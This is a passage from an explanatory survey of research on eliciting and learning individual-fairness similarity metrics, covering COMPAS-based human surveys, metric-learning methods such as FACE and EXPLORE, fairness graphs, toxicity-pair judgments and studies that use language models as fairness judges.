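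ProPublica investigated whether the scores were racially biased. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among defendants who were rearrested, it had rated 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants. The company behind COMPAS defended the scores using other measures, and the dispute helped make these records perhaps the most widely used in research on fair algorithms.

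The two-year file contains a mistake that carried over into most of those researchers' work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years unless they had been rearrested. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the file and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

An arrest is also an imperfect sign of a crime. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out that police patrol some places more heavily than others, which affects both the outcome in these records and the count of past arrests. They quote Sandra Mayson, who worked as a public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, three past arrests on a Black man's record suggested only that he had been living in the city, but on a white man's record they were a very bad sign. If she is right, two defendants may be similar despite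 having different records, or differ despite having identical ones.

### Asking whom to treat equally

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020; first released in 2019) starts from the idea that people often cannot explain what they mean by fairness but can recognise it in particular cases. A judge looks at two people, A and B, and chooses one of four answers: the algorithm must treat them alike, must treat A at least as well as B, must treat B at least as well as A, or may treat them in any way. Individual fairness has no equivalent of the second and third answers, because it limits only the size of the gap between how two people are treated. The framework also never computes a metric, so the answers don't have to obey the triangle inequality or even be consistent with each other.

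Each answer becomes a constraint on the algorithm. Let h(x) be the chance that the algorithm predicts that x will reoffend. If a judge says that it should treat x and y alike, then h(x) − h(y) and h(y) − h(x) must both be at most ε. Satisfying every judge might ruin the algorithm's accuracy, so the framework can also let a gap exceed ε by some amount a(x, y), as long as

Σ w(x, y) a(x, y) / m ≤ η.

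In this constraint, w is the share of judges who asked for it, m is the number of comparisons put to the panel, and η is a budget for violations. Suppose half of a panel wants two defendants treated alike, the algorithm's predictions for them differ by 0.4, and ε is 0.1. The excess over ε is 0.3, and with ten comparisons it uses 0.5 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.015 of the budget. Every objection therefore counts in proportion to its support, whereas under Bechavod and Roth's rule an objection has no effect unless a share q of the panel joins it. However, the algorithm determines which objections to override when it allocates the budget.

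To find the most accurate classifier within these limits, Jung and colleagues set up a repeated game between two players. In each round, one player puts penalties on the constraints that the current classifier violates. If the classifier rates x as much riskier than y, the penalty raises the loss for predicting that x will reoffend and lowers it for predicting that y will. The other player then picks the classifier with the lowest total loss. The final algorithm chooses at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

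Jung and colleagues proved that the algorithm comes close to the best possible accuracy, but it could be slow. With 5,829 defendants, it could take 1.2 billion rounds to get within two percentage points of the lowest possible error while exceeding each limit by no more than about 0.02. In their experiments, it settled within 1,000 rounds. The proof also assumes that the second player always finds the lowest-loss classifier, whereas the experiments used a heuristic that may miss it.

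Forty-three undergraduates at a research university each judged 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether an algorithm should treat the two equally. They saw each defendant's age, sex, race, juvenile record, number of past adult offences and type of charge, but not whether the police had arrested the defendant again. One sample pair was a white man of 25 with six past offences and a Black man of 29 with ten, both facing felony charges. Jung and colleagues gave the students no guidance on what fairness means, and note that a student who thought the police arrest minorities too readily could discount some of the Black man's record.

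For each student, Jung and colleagues then looked for the most accurate classifier that kept all of that student's chosen pairs within ε. With no constraints, the best classifier was wrong about 32 per cent of defendants. Some students' constraints allowed a large reduction in unequal treatment with a slight loss of accuracy. Others were so strict that the algorithm could do no better than mix its best classifier with coin tosses, which are wrong half the time.

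The algorithm tended to be less accurate for students who asked for more constraints, with a correlation of 0.69. But even among students who chose about 16 constraints, the error at ε = 0.3 varied by nearly 8 percentage points, out of a possible range of about 13. The range was limited because using the best classifier 30 per cent of the time and tossing a coin otherwise would satisfy any student at that tolerance, with an error of about 45 per cent.

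Jung and colleagues expected the error to rise most with constraints that paired a defendant who was rearrested with one who was not, since treating such a pair equally guarantees one mistake on average. But the number of such pairs was a weaker guide to the error, with a correlation of 0.489. They conclude that the difficulty of satisfying a student's constraints depends more on which ones the student chose than on how many there were or how far they conflicted with the outcomes. They present this as evidence that people differ in their conceptions of fairness, but some of the variation between students could be luck. Because the pairs were random, one student could have chosen constraints that were harder to satisfy than those of another student with identical views. To separate views from luck, all the students would have to judge the same pairs.

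The students chose 1,432 constraints. Enforcing all of them exactly reduced the algorithm's accuracy to that of a coin toss. When Jung and colleagues set ε to 0 and instead allowed violations within a budget η, the algorithm recovered its best accuracy with an average violation of about 25 per cent. They interpret this to mean that about a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty.

The same result shows that the most accurate classifier already agreed with the students fairly often. A classifier that labels 40 per cent of defendants as likely to reoffend gives different answers for 48 per cent of random pairs, about twice the share of the students' constraints that the algorithm had to drop. But the dropped constraints were the ones that would have reduced accuracy most, and these may be the ones where a student most wanted to overrule the data.

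Enforcing the students' constraints more strictly also tended to narrow the gap between Black and white defendants in the false positive rate, the share of people not rearrested whom the classifier labelled as likely to reoffend. This relationship was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups.

These accuracy figures depend on the reoffending rate, which was 46 per cent in the records that Jung and colleagues used. A classifier that predicts nobody will reoffend treats everyone equally and is wrong 46 per cent of the time on those records. It would be wrong only 36 per cent of the time on Barenstein's corrected file, so equal treatment would probably reduce accuracy less than the experiment suggests. Jung and colleagues also measured accuracy and fairness on the same records they had used to build the classifiers. They present the results as a demonstration of the method, not as grounds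 for changing COMPAS.

### Inferring similarity from predictions of risk

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) tested whether people's ordinary judgments already reveal whom they consider similar. If so, a regulator might not need to ask about fairness at all. Wang and colleagues argue that institutions already hold many past ratings of individuals, while someone would have to collect comparisons between people from scratch.

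Twenty-nine people in the United States who said they had served on a jury were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Nine were excluded for failing attention checks or finishing in under 45 minutes. The remaining 20 all rated the same 200 defendants. For each defendant, they said on a five-point scale how likely the person was to commit another crime within two years, whether the person should get bail, and how confident they were about bail. The survey took 71 minutes on average, or about 21 seconds per defendant.

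The former jurors earned a bonus of 10 cents for each bail decision that matched the defendant's later record and lost 10 cents for each one that did not. Their decisions matched 62.4 per cent of the time. They were only slightly more accurate when they felt confident.

Wang and colleagues then fitted Mahalanobis distances to the risk ratings in three ways. Two count defendants as similar if they received the same rating and as different otherwise, so a rating of 1 is no closer to 2 than to 5. The third turns the ratings into triplets, so if three defendants have ratings of 2, 3 and 5, for example, the distance should place the first closer to the second than to the third.

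A distance learned this way measures how similar two defendants are in perceived risk. Nobody asked the former jurors whether any two defendants deserved the same treatment, and the bonus rewarded them for predicting arrests. A juror who believed that police unfairly target one of two defendants would still have had a reason to predict that defendant's rearrest. The metric suits individual fairness only if defendants with equal perceived risk should count as similar, a moral premise that the survey did not test.

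The bail decisions suggest that the jurors themselves did not all treat risk as decisive.

| Juror's own rating of the risk | Average share granted bail | Strictest juror | Most lenient juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely to reoffend | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

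At least one juror refused bail to every defendant they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while another granted it to more than three quarters of those they rated the same way. The lenient juror could expect to lose money by doing so, which suggests that something besides the bonus influenced the answers, perhaps a belief that people should be free before trial. The jurors may also have used the scale differently, with some applying "extremely likely" to only a few defendants and others to many. A metric fitted to the ratings does not capture the causes of these differences.

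The evidence that the learned distances work better than plain ones is also limited. Wang and colleagues trained each method on 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60, repeating this ten times. On the human ratings, the learned distances were slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting a defendant's rating from those of similar defendants, and clearly better at ordering triplets.

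Wang and colleagues' detailed figures come from a separate test, in which they replaced the human ratings with COMPAS scores. The figures below show the share of triplets that each distance put in the wrong order. The minimum difference is how far apart two defendants' scores had to be for the two to be compared in a triplet.

| Minimum difference in COMPAS score | Straight-line distance | Learned distance |
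|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 ± 0.037 | 0.38 ± 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.40 ± 0.027 | 0.37 ± 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.35 ± 0.031 | 0.30 ± 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.31 ± 0.033 | 0.29 ± 0.060 |

Wang and colleagues write that the learned distance performs better "by a large margin". The gains are between 0.02 and 0.05, and in every row the two error ranges overlap. The improvement may still be real, since both distances may do well or badly on the same test defendants, but showing this would require comparing them test by test. Even the best result gets 29 per cent of triplets wrong, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. And because these triplets came from COMPAS scores rather than any person's judgment, success here would only mean imitating the tool.

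### Asking about similarity and tolerance separately

Shah, who proved the bounds on satisfying several standards at once, also ran two surveys for the same paper. In one, participants judged which defendants are similar, and in the other, they judged how far apart the defendants' risk scores may be.

In the similarity survey, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants. The profiles left out race, although a heading named the population. The annotators answered the question "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" The instructions defined similarly situated defendants as "comparable enough that assigning significantly different risk scores would be unfair". Fleisher had argued that nobody can judge similarity without a prior view of what is fair. Shah's instructions are consistent with this argument, since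 they define similarity in terms of what the annotator considers unfair.

Kappa was 0.549 for one population and 0.512 for the other. If the annotators called about half the pairs similar, two of them would have agreed on roughly three pairs in four. Shah then took the majority answer for each pair and fitted a Mahalanobis distance, using the model

probability of "similar" = 1 / (1 + exp(−5[1 − d(x, y)])).

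A pair at distance 1 is equally likely to be labelled "similar" or "not similar". The chance of "similar" is 92 per cent at a distance of 0.5 and 8 per cent at 1.5. Because a distance of 1 marks the boundary between the two labels, this fixes the scale, which triplet queries cannot do. But the majority vote discards most of the disagreement among annotators. A pair that six of the ten annotators called similar counts the same as a pair that all ten did, and Shah counted a tie as "not similar".

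For the tolerance survey, Shah recruited 30 Black and 30 white respondents through Prolific. Each judged 200 pairs of defendants of their own race, for 12,000 judgments. The two defendants in each pair were within distance 1 of each other. Respondents saw both defendants, a risk score for each from a simple statistical model, and the gap between the scores, then said whether the gap was acceptable for similarly situated defendants.

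The instructions told respondents that an earlier phase had confirmed that the defendants were similar. But Shah selected the pairs using the fitted distance, so the annotators may never have seen a particular pair. A respondent who thought two defendants were quite different had no way to say so, except perhaps by accepting a larger gap. Some of the measured tolerance could therefore reflect disagreement about similarity.

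Shah used two methods to summarise each respondent's answers. The first fits a curve to the answers and finds the gap the respondent would accept half the time. The second raises a cutoff in steps of 0.01 as long as the respondent accepts at least 90 per cent of the gaps below it.

| | Black respondents judging Black defendants | White respondents judging white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap accepted half the time | 0.039 | 0.063 |
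| Median cutoff with 90% acceptance | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Middle half of the 90% cutoffs | 0.020 to 0.100 | 0.035 to 0.178 |
| Share of all gaps accepted | 42% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.43 |

White respondents seem more tolerant on both summaries, but the difference could easily be chance. For the 90 per cent cutoffs, Shah's 95 per cent bootstrap interval for the difference in medians runs from −0.035 to 0.075. It includes zero and negative values, so the data are compatible with equal medians or with Black respondents being the more tolerant group. Statistical tests on the two summaries gave p-values between 0.05 and 0.14. The survey collected 12,000 judgments, but the number of people is what matters for this comparison, and there were only 30 in each group.

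A larger survey of the same design could not settle the question either. Respondents judged only defendants of their own race, so the two groups saw different people, whom Shah had selected with different distances. White respondents might accept larger gaps because of their own views or because of something about the pairs they saw. Separating these explanations would require both groups to judge both sets of defendants.

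The differences within each group are easier to establish. Among white respondents and among Black respondents, the middle half of the cutoffs spans a factor of five. The acceptance rates and kappa imply that two members of the same group would give the same answer to a little over 70 per cent of the gaps. Setting one tolerance for each community would therefore overrule many of its members.

### Removing violations without changing any decision

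Shah used the median tolerances, 0.039 for Black defendants and 0.063 for white defendants, to test several prediction models. A violation is a pair within distance 1 whose scores differ by more than the tolerance. Training a model with penalties for large gaps reduced violations at a small cost in accuracy. A much cruder method eliminated them at no cost in accuracy at all. It moves every score h toward one half by the same factor, α:

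new score = 0.5 + α(h − 0.5).

Suppose two similar white defendants have scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The gap of 0.2 is more than three times the tolerance. With α at 0.1, the scores become 0.51 and 0.49, and the gap of 0.02 is well within the tolerance. But a court that detains everyone with a score above 0.5 would still detain the first defendant and release the second.

| Model | Pairs in violation | Correct predictions | Brier loss |
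|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a tolerance of 0.10 | 22.1% | 68.1% | 0.211 |
| Trained with the survey tolerances | 3.4% | 67.2% | 0.218 |
| First model, α = 0.5 | 2.0% | 68.1% | 0.224 |
| First model, α = 0.1 | 0% | 68.1% | 0.244 |

Brier loss is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a rearrest and 0 for none. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.25, so at α = 0.1 the scores contain very little information about risk. The yes-or-no predictions don't change, though, because every score stays on the same side of 0.5.

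Whether shrinking the scores makes the algorithm fairer depends on how the court uses them. In the framework of Dwork and colleagues, a score is a person's actual chance in a lottery, so shrinking the scores would change the two defendants' chances of detention from 60 and 40 per cent to 51 and 49, a real move toward equal treatment. A court that applies a cutoff would treat them exactly as it did before. An auditor who measures gaps between scores would report no violations in either case, so the auditor needs to measure D on the court's decisions. A court could also recover the original scores by reversing the formula.

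That result would hold for any metric, but we can learn little about the annotators' standard from the percentages in the table. Shah fitted the distances to seven features: age, past offences, three counts of juvenile offences, type of charge and sex. The training comparison kept the first five but replaced type of charge and sex with two COMPAS risk scores. It therefore applied the weights that reflected how much the annotators cared about a felony charge or a defendant's sex to scores the annotators had never seen. Shah acknowledges that the distances keep their meaning only with the original features, so a violation rate of 3.4 per cent does not mean that the annotators would object to that share of the pairs.

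### How the question changes the answer

| Study | Who answered | What they judged | What the answers produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | 43 undergraduates | Whether to treat two defendants equally | Constraints on a classifier |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 former jurors | How likely one defendant is to reoffend | A distance based on perceived risk |
| Shah, similarity | Ten annotators per population | Whether two defendants are similarly situated | A distance with a boundary at 1 |
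| Shah, tolerance | 30 Black and 30 white respondents | Whether a gap between two scores is acceptable | A tolerance for each population |

An earlier example paired a white man of 25 with six past offences and a Black man of 29 with ten. Someone who thinks police arrest Black men too readily might tell Jung and colleagues to treat the two equally. The same person, paid by Wang and colleagues to predict arrests, might rate the second man as the greater risk, and the learned distance would place the two apart. Shah's survey would never include this pair, because it compared only defendants of the same race. Yet Dwork and colleagues thought human insight might be most necessary for comparisons across groups.

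People can also interpret the same question differently. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed eight social work students and four parents about an algorithm that flags reports of child abuse. For each of 14 pairs of invented cases, participants said which child the algorithm should prioritise, or whether it should treat both equally. All 12 agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious. Most wanted equal priority when the cases differed only in race or gender. When the cases differed only in the child's age, six put the younger child first and five wanted equal priority.

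Because participants thought aloud, Cheng and colleagues learned why the participants disagreed. Some favoured younger children because a four-year-old is less able to describe abuse than a twelve-year-old, while others thought that age alone shouldn't matter. The interviews also showed that some participants called a decision unfair when they meant that the algorithm had made a mistake about one child, not that it had treated two children inconsistently. A web survey would miss this confusion. The undergraduates in Jung and colleagues' experiment saw no predictions, so they could not have had quite the same confusion, but nobody recorded their reasons. Some may have chosen "equal" because they expected both defendants to reoffend.

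None of the three studies of defendants reports whether people gave the same answer when asked about the same pair twice, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement between judges is lasting and how much is hesitation that would also make one person's answers vary. The researchers also did not ask anyone a triplet query, although much of the theory relies on such queries. Wang and colleagues built their triplets from ratings of single defendants. No one showed judges the finished algorithm and asked whether it treated people as the judges had intended, which would be the most direct check on a learned standard.

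None of the researchers put their questions to defendants. Former jurors have some experience of criminal courts, and Shah's respondents shared a race with the people they judged, but neither group was chosen because the algorithm's decisions affected them. Cheng and colleagues also found their parents through social media and parent groups, not among families that an agency had investigated. Jung and colleagues suggest asking inmates the same questions, but say they did not because inmates are hard to reach. Participants in all these studies worked from a few recorded details, such as age and past arrests. Defendants might weigh those details differently, and they might also object to the selection, since a defendant who knew why the police had stopped him could not have added that.

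## Experiments that infer similarity from data and text

Shah's tolerance survey alone took 12,000 judgments. Other researchers have tried to collect far fewer by inferring similarity from existing material, such as lists of names, risk scores and the outputs of language models. These methods still depend on people's views of who is alike, but those people may not know they are setting a standard of fairness.

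### Ignoring the ways in which comparable people differ

In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) assume that people agree about fairness more than they disagree, and try to build a metric from what people agree on. Both of their methods learn a Mahalanobis distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to words or records so that related items get similar numbers.

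Their method FACE needs a group of examples that someone declares comparable for the task. Any differences within the group must then be irrelevant. FACE finds the directions in which the group's members vary most and gives those directions no weight.

Suppose an employer records each applicant's test score and number of internships in standardised units. A regulator picks out three applicants whom she considers equally able but whose parents had different amounts of money. Their records are (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6), so each step up in wealth adds 0.6 to the test score and 0.8 to internships. FACE removes the direction (0.6, 0.8), which leaves

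d(x, y) = |0.8 × gap in test score − 0.6 × gap in internships|.

The table applies this distance to four pairs of new applicants. Ordinary straight-line distance puts every pair exactly 1 apart.

| Gap in test score | Gap in internships | Distance after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 1 |

The applicants in the first row count as identical even if one earned both advantages through hard work, because the two features don't record how an applicant got those advantages.

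FACE also depends on the regulator choosing her group well. Mukherjee and colleagues proved a bound on the error in the learned weights, but only part of it shrinks as the number of examples grows. If irrelevant differences within the group vary r times as much as everything else, the fixed part is 1/(r − 1). This is 0.25 when r is 5 and 1 when r is 2. An error of 1 is the largest possible, so when r is 2 the bound is uninformative however many examples the regulator supplies.

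For less tidy data they offer EXPLORE, which learns from pairs that someone has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the probability of the label "comparable" is

2 / (1 + exp(d(x, y)²)),

which is 100 per cent at a distance of 0, 54 per cent at 1 and 4 per cent at 2. EXPLORE then finds the weights that make the actual labels most probable. It tolerates inconsistent labels better than FACE does, but it cannot make full use of a large group that really is comparable.

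### Baby names and salaries as the standard

Mukherjee and colleagues collected no human judgments of similarity for their main experiment. They gave FACE the embeddings of 1,200 popular baby names from New York City, reasoning that a task such as résumé screening should treat all names alike. They gave EXPLORE 50,000 pairs of those names as comparable examples, and 50,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word as examples that are not comparable. The positive and negative words came from a list that other researchers had compiled to analyse customer reviews.

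They then ran ten standard word-association tests. Three concern harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, and both methods preserved all of these. The other seven concern race, gender or age, for example whether European-American names lie closer to pleasant words than African-American names do. With EXPLORE, five of the seven associations were no longer statistically significant. With FACE, four lost significance when the method removed three directions, three when it removed ten, and five when it removed 50. A researcher cannot work out which number to use from the idea that names are comparable.

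The name list also affected which biases disappeared. All three racial associations were no longer statistically significant under any version of FACE, but the link between male words and mathematics remained under both methods. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding gendered words to the list. Removing 50 directions slightly strengthened the association between young people's names and pleasant words, raising the effect size from 1.0 in the original embeddings to 1.16.

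In a second experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues used records of 48,842 people to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They labelled a man and a woman comparable if both earned more than that or both earned less, and labelled any two people not comparable if only one earned more. Salary therefore defined similarity. If an employer pays a man 55,000 dollars and a woman 45,000 for the same work, EXPLORE learns that they are different. Mukherjee and colleagues partly offset this by removing a direction that predicts gender.

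| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction if marital status changes | Same prediction if race or gender changes | Largest gender gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.216 |
| Fair training, earlier metric | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.087 |
| Fair training, EXPLORE | 79.4% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 0.084 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and the accuracy for low earners. Most of the improvement over the ordinary classifier also appears with the earlier metric, so it comes mainly from the fair training method. EXPLORE adds a little. None of these measures shows whether anyone would agree that the people EXPLORE places close together are alike.

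### A graph of people who deserve the same

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) doubt that experts can put a number on how different two people are, but think they can often say who is equally deserving. They record these answers in a fairness graph, which joins two people if they should receive similar treatment. If an expert can compare everybody directly, she sorts people into classes, and the graph joins the members of each class. If she cannot, she ranks each group separately, and the graph joins people who fall in the same slice of their group's ranking. For example, a recruiter may not know how many citations in programming languages equal 1,000 in machine learning, but could still name the top tenth of researchers in each field.

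The next step replaces each person's features with a shorter list, z, chosen to minimise

(1 − γ) Σ wˣ(i, j) ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + γ Σ wᶠ(i, j) ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖².

The weight wˣ is positive for pairs of people whose recorded features, apart from race, are close, and wᶠ is 1 for pairs joined in the graph. Each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones, and a constraint prevents everyone from having the same z. As γ approaches 1, the method keeps the combinations of features on which joined people differ least, much as FACE does. A court or bank can then train any ordinary classifier on z without needing judgments about new people.

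Lahoti and colleagues tested this on 1,993 American communities, predicting which were violent. Their judges were current and former residents who had rated neighbourhoods from one to five stars for crime and safety on niche.com. These ratings covered about 1,500 communities. Residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhoods, as Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge, and four stars may mean different things in different places.

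The new representation gave joined communities more similar predictions than any rival method, but it predicted violence less accurately and was less consistent between communities with similar records. It needed 30 to 40 per cent of the ratings to come close to its best result. With 10 per cent of the ratings, consistency between joined communities was 59 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when all the ratings were used.

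For the COMPAS data, Lahoti and colleagues ranked Black defendants and other defendants separately by their COMPAS scores, so the company that sells the tool, whose formula is secret, decided who was similar to whom. On these data, the method was no better than competing methods at treating people joined in the graph alike, but it made the two groups' error rates nearly equal. In both datasets, giving the graph more weight made predictions slightly worse for the majority or comparison group and better for the disadvantaged one, with an overall loss of a few percentage points.

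### When equal rank counts as equal merit

Joining people of equal rank means assuming that merit is spread the same way in both groups. In the records that Lahoti and colleagues used, police rearrested 55 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of the others. If each group were ranked perfectly, with everyone who was rearrested above everyone who was not, a Black defendant halfway down one list would have been rearrested, but the graph would join that person to someone halfway down the other list who had not been. The same mismatch would occur at every rank between 41 and 55 per cent from the top, which covers 14 per cent of each group.

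Whether this is a mistake depends on why the groups differ.

| Reason for the difference | Effect of joining equal ranks |
|---|---|
| Police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct | Corrects the records |
| Past injustice has made one group's actual risk higher | Treats unequal risks alike, as a deliberate policy |
| Discouragement keeps all but the strongest members of one group from applying for a job | Undervalues the people who did apply |

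Lahoti and colleagues say that their graph joins people "irrespective of their true risk", and describe this as an assumption that opposes keeping historically disadvantaged groups down. If people of equal rank get equal scores, any cutoff selects the same share of each group, so the near-equal rates of positive predictions that they report for COMPAS follow largely from how they built the graph.

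### Asking which comments a moderator should treat alike

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) used software to propose comparisons for people to judge. The task was to decide which online comments are toxic enough to delete. A fair classifier should usually make the same decision if a comment mentions Muslims instead of Christians, but simple word swaps can go wrong. Swapping colours turns "white house" into "black house", and calling a film "so gay" is an insult in a way that calling it "so old" is not.

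Dorner and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of comments in three ways. For 42,500 pairs, they replaced words from a long list of terms associated with each group. For another 42,500, one model located the words that indicated a group, and a second model replaced them with words about a different group. They produced the remaining 15,000 with GPT-3, an early large language model, mostly by prompting it to rewrite a comment to be about another group or to clean up a comment produced by word replacement.

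Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. They could also answer that it would be more justifiable to delete only the first, that it would be more justifiable to delete only the second, or that either would be acceptable. In one study, nine workers judged each of 720 pairs, which swapped mentions of men and women, Black and white people, or Christians and Muslims.

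| How the pair was made | Answers that unequal treatment is unfair | Pairs where most workers said so |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Filling in gaps | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |

Agreement was lower on 500 pairs drawn at random from the full range of groups, where workers favoured equal treatment in 70.9 per cent of answers and 78.8 per cent of majority votes. Many workers objected, for instance, to pairs that replaced "boys" with "Hindus", because the new comment could read as mockery.

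Even these figures may overstate how much people agree. To take part, workers had to give the expected answer on nine of ten practice pairs that Dorner and colleagues considered relatively obvious. A pilot had confirmed those answers with other workers, but the test could still exclude people with unusual views as well as bots and careless workers. For the random pairs, workers also had to say what "the average American" would think, so someone who believes that most Americans are prejudiced would have to report that prejudice.

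Dorner and colleagues used 5,490 labelled pairs to train a model to predict which other pairs deserve equal treatment. It was right 79.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent for always answering "equal". It found only 15 per cent of the pairs that people thought a moderator could treat differently. The labels were part of the problem. When two more workers judged 500 doubtful pairs that both the model and the original worker had marked for equal treatment, the majority judged against equal treatment for 47 per cent of them. After training on the revised labels, the model found 29 per cent of the pairs that people thought could be treated differently.

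The final step was to train toxicity classifiers with a penalty for scoring the two comments in a pair differently.

| Pairs used in training | Same verdict on pairs that people wanted treated alike | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 88.2% |
| Swaps from a list of 50 terms | 92.8% | 87.1% |
| Swaps from the longer list | 95.8% | 87.2% |
| All 100,000 pairs | 96.5% | 85.9% |
| Pairs kept by the model trained on workers' answers | 97.4% | 85.9% |

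Word lists alone achieved most of the improvement. The last two results differ by less than their margins of error, so filtering by the workers' answers had no clear effect. Filtering seemed to help when Dorner and colleagues added 10,000 bad pairs, each joining a toxic comment to a harmless one. Average balanced accuracy was then 79.3 per cent with the filter and 71.1 per cent without it, though the unfiltered results varied widely. Human answers are therefore most useful for catching bad pairs, and when most of the proposed pairs are good, whoever writes the lists and prompts has more influence than the workers.

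### Language models as the judges

More recent studies use language models as judges and people only to check them. In *AccessEval* (2025), three models scored answers for bias about disability, and their scores had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 with human ratings (1 means the same order). *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tested two models on 100 stories that might contain gender bias. Depending on the question, the models matched the majority of four human annotators 69 to 86 per cent of the time. Both papers cite these figures to support replacing most human annotation.

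In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) relied more heavily on a model. They had GPT-4o-mini label 255,000 steps of written reasoning as biased or unbiased, then trained a second model on those labels to favour unbiased reasoning in later decisions. On COMPAS data, the second model reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants by 25 to 75 per cent without losing accuracy. Their co-author Richard Zemel also helped write the original definition of individual fairness.

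Three of the paper's authors each labelled 100 steps to check GPT-4o-mini's labels. The model's labels matched theirs 75 per cent of the time, and theirs matched each other's 88 per cent of the time. Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but the model labelled 79 per cent of all steps unbiased, so many matches could occur by chance. If the authors used the labels in the same proportions, kappa would be about 0.25 between model and person and 0.64 between people.

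Agreement is lower still on what counts as a fair share. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people who had judged imaginary divisions of ten treasures among four pirates. The models matched individual people's answers 55 to 67 per cent of the time. The newest, GPT-5.6 Terra, matched them 61 per cent of the time, less often than a much smaller model. Models and people agreed most about very large and very small shares, where people also agreed with each other. For shares in between, the models were generally stricter than people. About half the time, people accepted shares that met only a weakened standard of fairness, while the most advanced models almost never accepted them.

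The wording of the question also affected models and people differently. People called 73 per cent of shares acceptable when asked outright, but kept only 31 per cent when they could swap with another pirate. DeepSeek-R1 called 25 per cent acceptable and kept 46 per cent. Han and colleagues then trained two models on the human answers. One improved on some questions by learning to give the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate when offered swaps. A regulator who replaced a panel with such a model would lose the disagreement the panel is meant to represent.

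In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided human ratings because recruiters can be biased too. They had language models extract the qualifications from 186 job advertisements and write résumés to match. Two résumés counted as equal if they contained the same listed qualifications, and a model passed if it declined to choose between them. For software engineers, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 99 per cent of the time, GPT-5 98 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 18 per cent.

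A model can score highly just because it tends not to choose. Llama 3.3 70B made no choice in 96 per cent of equal pairs, but also in 26 per cent of pairs where one applicant was better qualified. The test also covers only the easiest kind of similarity. It cannot show whether a model would treat equally good applicants as equal when their strengths differ, a comparison that Dwork said a good metric has to make.

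### Effort saved and choices moved

Inferring similarity from data and text saves a lot of human effort. A list of 1,200 names makes 719,400 pairs comparable, and Hall and colleagues obtained 255,000 labels after checking a few hundred by hand. In each case, though, some document or group of people supplied the judgment that a panel would have made.

| Source | What defines similarity | The moral choice it contains |
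|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, words | New York's popular baby names | Differences between names never matter |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, income | Salaries | Existing pay reflects what people deserve |
| Lahoti and colleagues, COMPAS | A company's risk scores | Equal rank means equal merit |
| Dorner and colleagues | Word lists, prompts and crowdworkers | Which groups a moderator must treat alike |
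| Hall and colleagues | A prompt and GPT-4o-mini | What counts as a stereotype |
| Castleman and colleagues | Job advertisements | Employers ask only for what the job needs |

A rejected applicant can read a job advertisement and argue that the work doesn't require a degree, but has much less to argue with when similarity comes from an embedding. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used an embedding to pair each question in a medical exam with its nearest neighbour, then instructed a language model to give similar questions similar scores. Accuracy rose from 68 to 84 per cent, but they didn't test the pairs without the fairness instruction, so the gain may come from reading two related questions together. They also didn't ask doctors whether the paired patients were alike.

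A threshold can also obscure a choice about how to measure similarity. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that gives a model two prompts differing only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and reports a "fairness bug" if the responses differ too much. To choose the outcome distance, D, its developers compared three measures of text similarity at a threshold of 0.9 and kept the one that found bugs most consistently. A measure can do well on that test by flagging differences in wording that the people affected would consider harmless.

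## Legal practice in deciding who is comparable

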